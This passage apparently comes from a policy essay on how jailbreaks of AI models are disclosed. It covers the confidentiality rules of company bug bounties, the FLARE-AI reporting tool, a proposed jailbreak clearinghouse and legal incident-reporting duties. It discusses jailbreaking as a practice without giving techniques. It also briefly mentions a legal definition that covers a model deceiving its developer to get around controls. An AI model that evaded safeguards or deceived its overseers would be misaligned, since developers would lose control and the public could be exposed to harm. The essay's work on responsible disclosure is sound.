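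The biology bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI don't make this distinction. Under Anthropic's rules, participants may say that the programme exists and they belong to it. Without the company's consent, they may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or describe the safeguards or the models they tested. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these duties have no end date. They say the agreements also stop participants from telling governments about their findings, and leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

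The companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of its latest model to attack, along with a set of harmful biological questions that it doesn't want circulated. If a jailbreak leaks early, someone could use it before it is fixed. Fixes are often partial, so even a "resolved" jailbreak may help someone find a new one. These reasons don't explain why participants should have to keep secret forever even the fact that they found a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements help the companies' reputations more than they help the public.

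They want agreements that cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. This division is sensible, and developers could adopt it on their own.

Strict terms may also drive testers away. Moussouris, the bug-bounty expert who reviewed the Fable 5 report, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Hacker News commenters discussing OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 complained that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. One said the subject interested them but the agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away, and OpenAI may have had plenty of applicants.

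People who don't join a bounty have few other ways to report a flaw. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, and Barton-Cooper's own report to SpaceXAI got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact people they knew at the companies to get attention for their findings. Many other jailbreakers post on X instead.

Anthropic's programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open than its biology programme. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, unpaid, without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also report it to other developers, and publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. The timing supports their explanation,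 but Anthropic could also argue that defenders learn more from a published hacking technique than from a published route to a pathogen, and that fixing a software flaw is easier than vaccinating a population. That would justify keeping biological prompts and answers secret for longer, but not closing the biology programme to everyone who declines to sign a confidentiality agreement.

### FLARE-AI, from form to coordinator

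A tester whose jailbreak works on three companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company that has one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One of OpenAI's forms had the fewest fields, with 7, and MITRE's had the most, with 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who sort reports said this was critical to deciding what to handle first.

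On 1 July 2026, the researchers released FLARE-AI, a free, open-source website meant to replace the repeated forms with a single form.

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual abuse images of children. She answers no, yes and no. If she had answered yes to the third, the site would have sent her to the proper authorities without accepting the material, because even possessing it as evidence can be a crime.
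2. Her answers determine which further questions she sees. Because a malicious person could use the jailbreak, there are questions about attackers. Six fields are compulsory, and the full form has up to 30.
3. She names the affected models. The site then links to company policies that the behaviour may break and suggests where to send the report.
4. The site produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and stop there, because the site keeps no copy by default.
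5. If she wants to send it, she chooses from developers, security agencies, incident databases and coordinators. The site has already ticked the ones that match her description.
6. A report sent to CERT/CC goes into VINCE, its platform for handling vulnerabilities. Specialists there review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number or a public note, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

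The fifth step mostly didn't work when the site launched. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the site as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, it produces a list of recipients and a file that the tester has to send herself, though this still saves her some writing. The team consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs.

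The sixth step may not suit many jailbreaks either. The CVE system defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A prompt that makes a chatbot leak another user's files fits that definition, but one that gets it to give instructions for making a poison may harm none of the three. Cattell and colleagues argued in 2024 for a separate system for AI flaws, with an independent panel to settle disputes over whether a model's behaviour falls outside its intended purpose.

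A working jailbreak sent to a dozen organisations can also leak from any of them. By default, Project Zero shares its reports only with the vendor responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing increase the risk of leaks and slow down patches. FLARE-AI lets the tester choose the recipients. For a dangerous jailbreak, the tester would do better to send the full prompt only to the affected developers and a coordinator, and leave it out of reports to public databases.

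### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI as a first step towards an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. The clearinghouse would check who submits them, rate each jailbreak by a common standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward, and release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models.

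The common start date is the most useful part, since no company would learn about the flaw from a rival's announcement. The statistics would put pressure on slow developers, as Project Zero's deadlines did. The weak point is that the developers would fund the rewards, and a clearinghouse that depends on their money might hesitate to publish figures that embarrass them. Anyone who broke into the clearinghouse would also find unfixed jailbreaks for every major model.

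The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered a private agreement under which its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share information about jailbreaks. Outsiders can't tell how much the members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish that information.

The US government is also planning a clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities found by AI. According to *Policy Pulse*, an executive order of June 2026 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies to set up a clearinghouse that checks these vulnerabilities and coordinates the patches. That description doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks of the AI models themselves.

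### What companies must report by law

All the arrangements described so far are voluntary. Several laws now require companies to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, but each requirement applies only to a particular kind of event.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | An attacker exploits a vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | First warning within 24 hours |
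| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
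| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. In late June, *Policy Pulse* reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency had not yet formally set up the platform for receiving reports. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

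A successful test normally triggers none of these duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability counts as exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, which excludes a tester acting in good faith. The AI Act's duties apply only after an incident has led to serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights. If a tester shows that a recruitment system would reject qualified women, the duty to report arises only once the system has rejected real applicants this way.

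California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deception need not harm anyone, but the law excludes behaviour that appears in a test designed to provoke it. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is therefore not reportable in itself, even if the developer rates it as severe.

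A tester's report of a jailbreak may still trigger one of these duties if the developer searches its logs and finds that someone has already used the same technique to cause serious harm. The duty would be to tell an authority, and none of these rules requires the developer to warn competitors that the jailbreak also works on their models.
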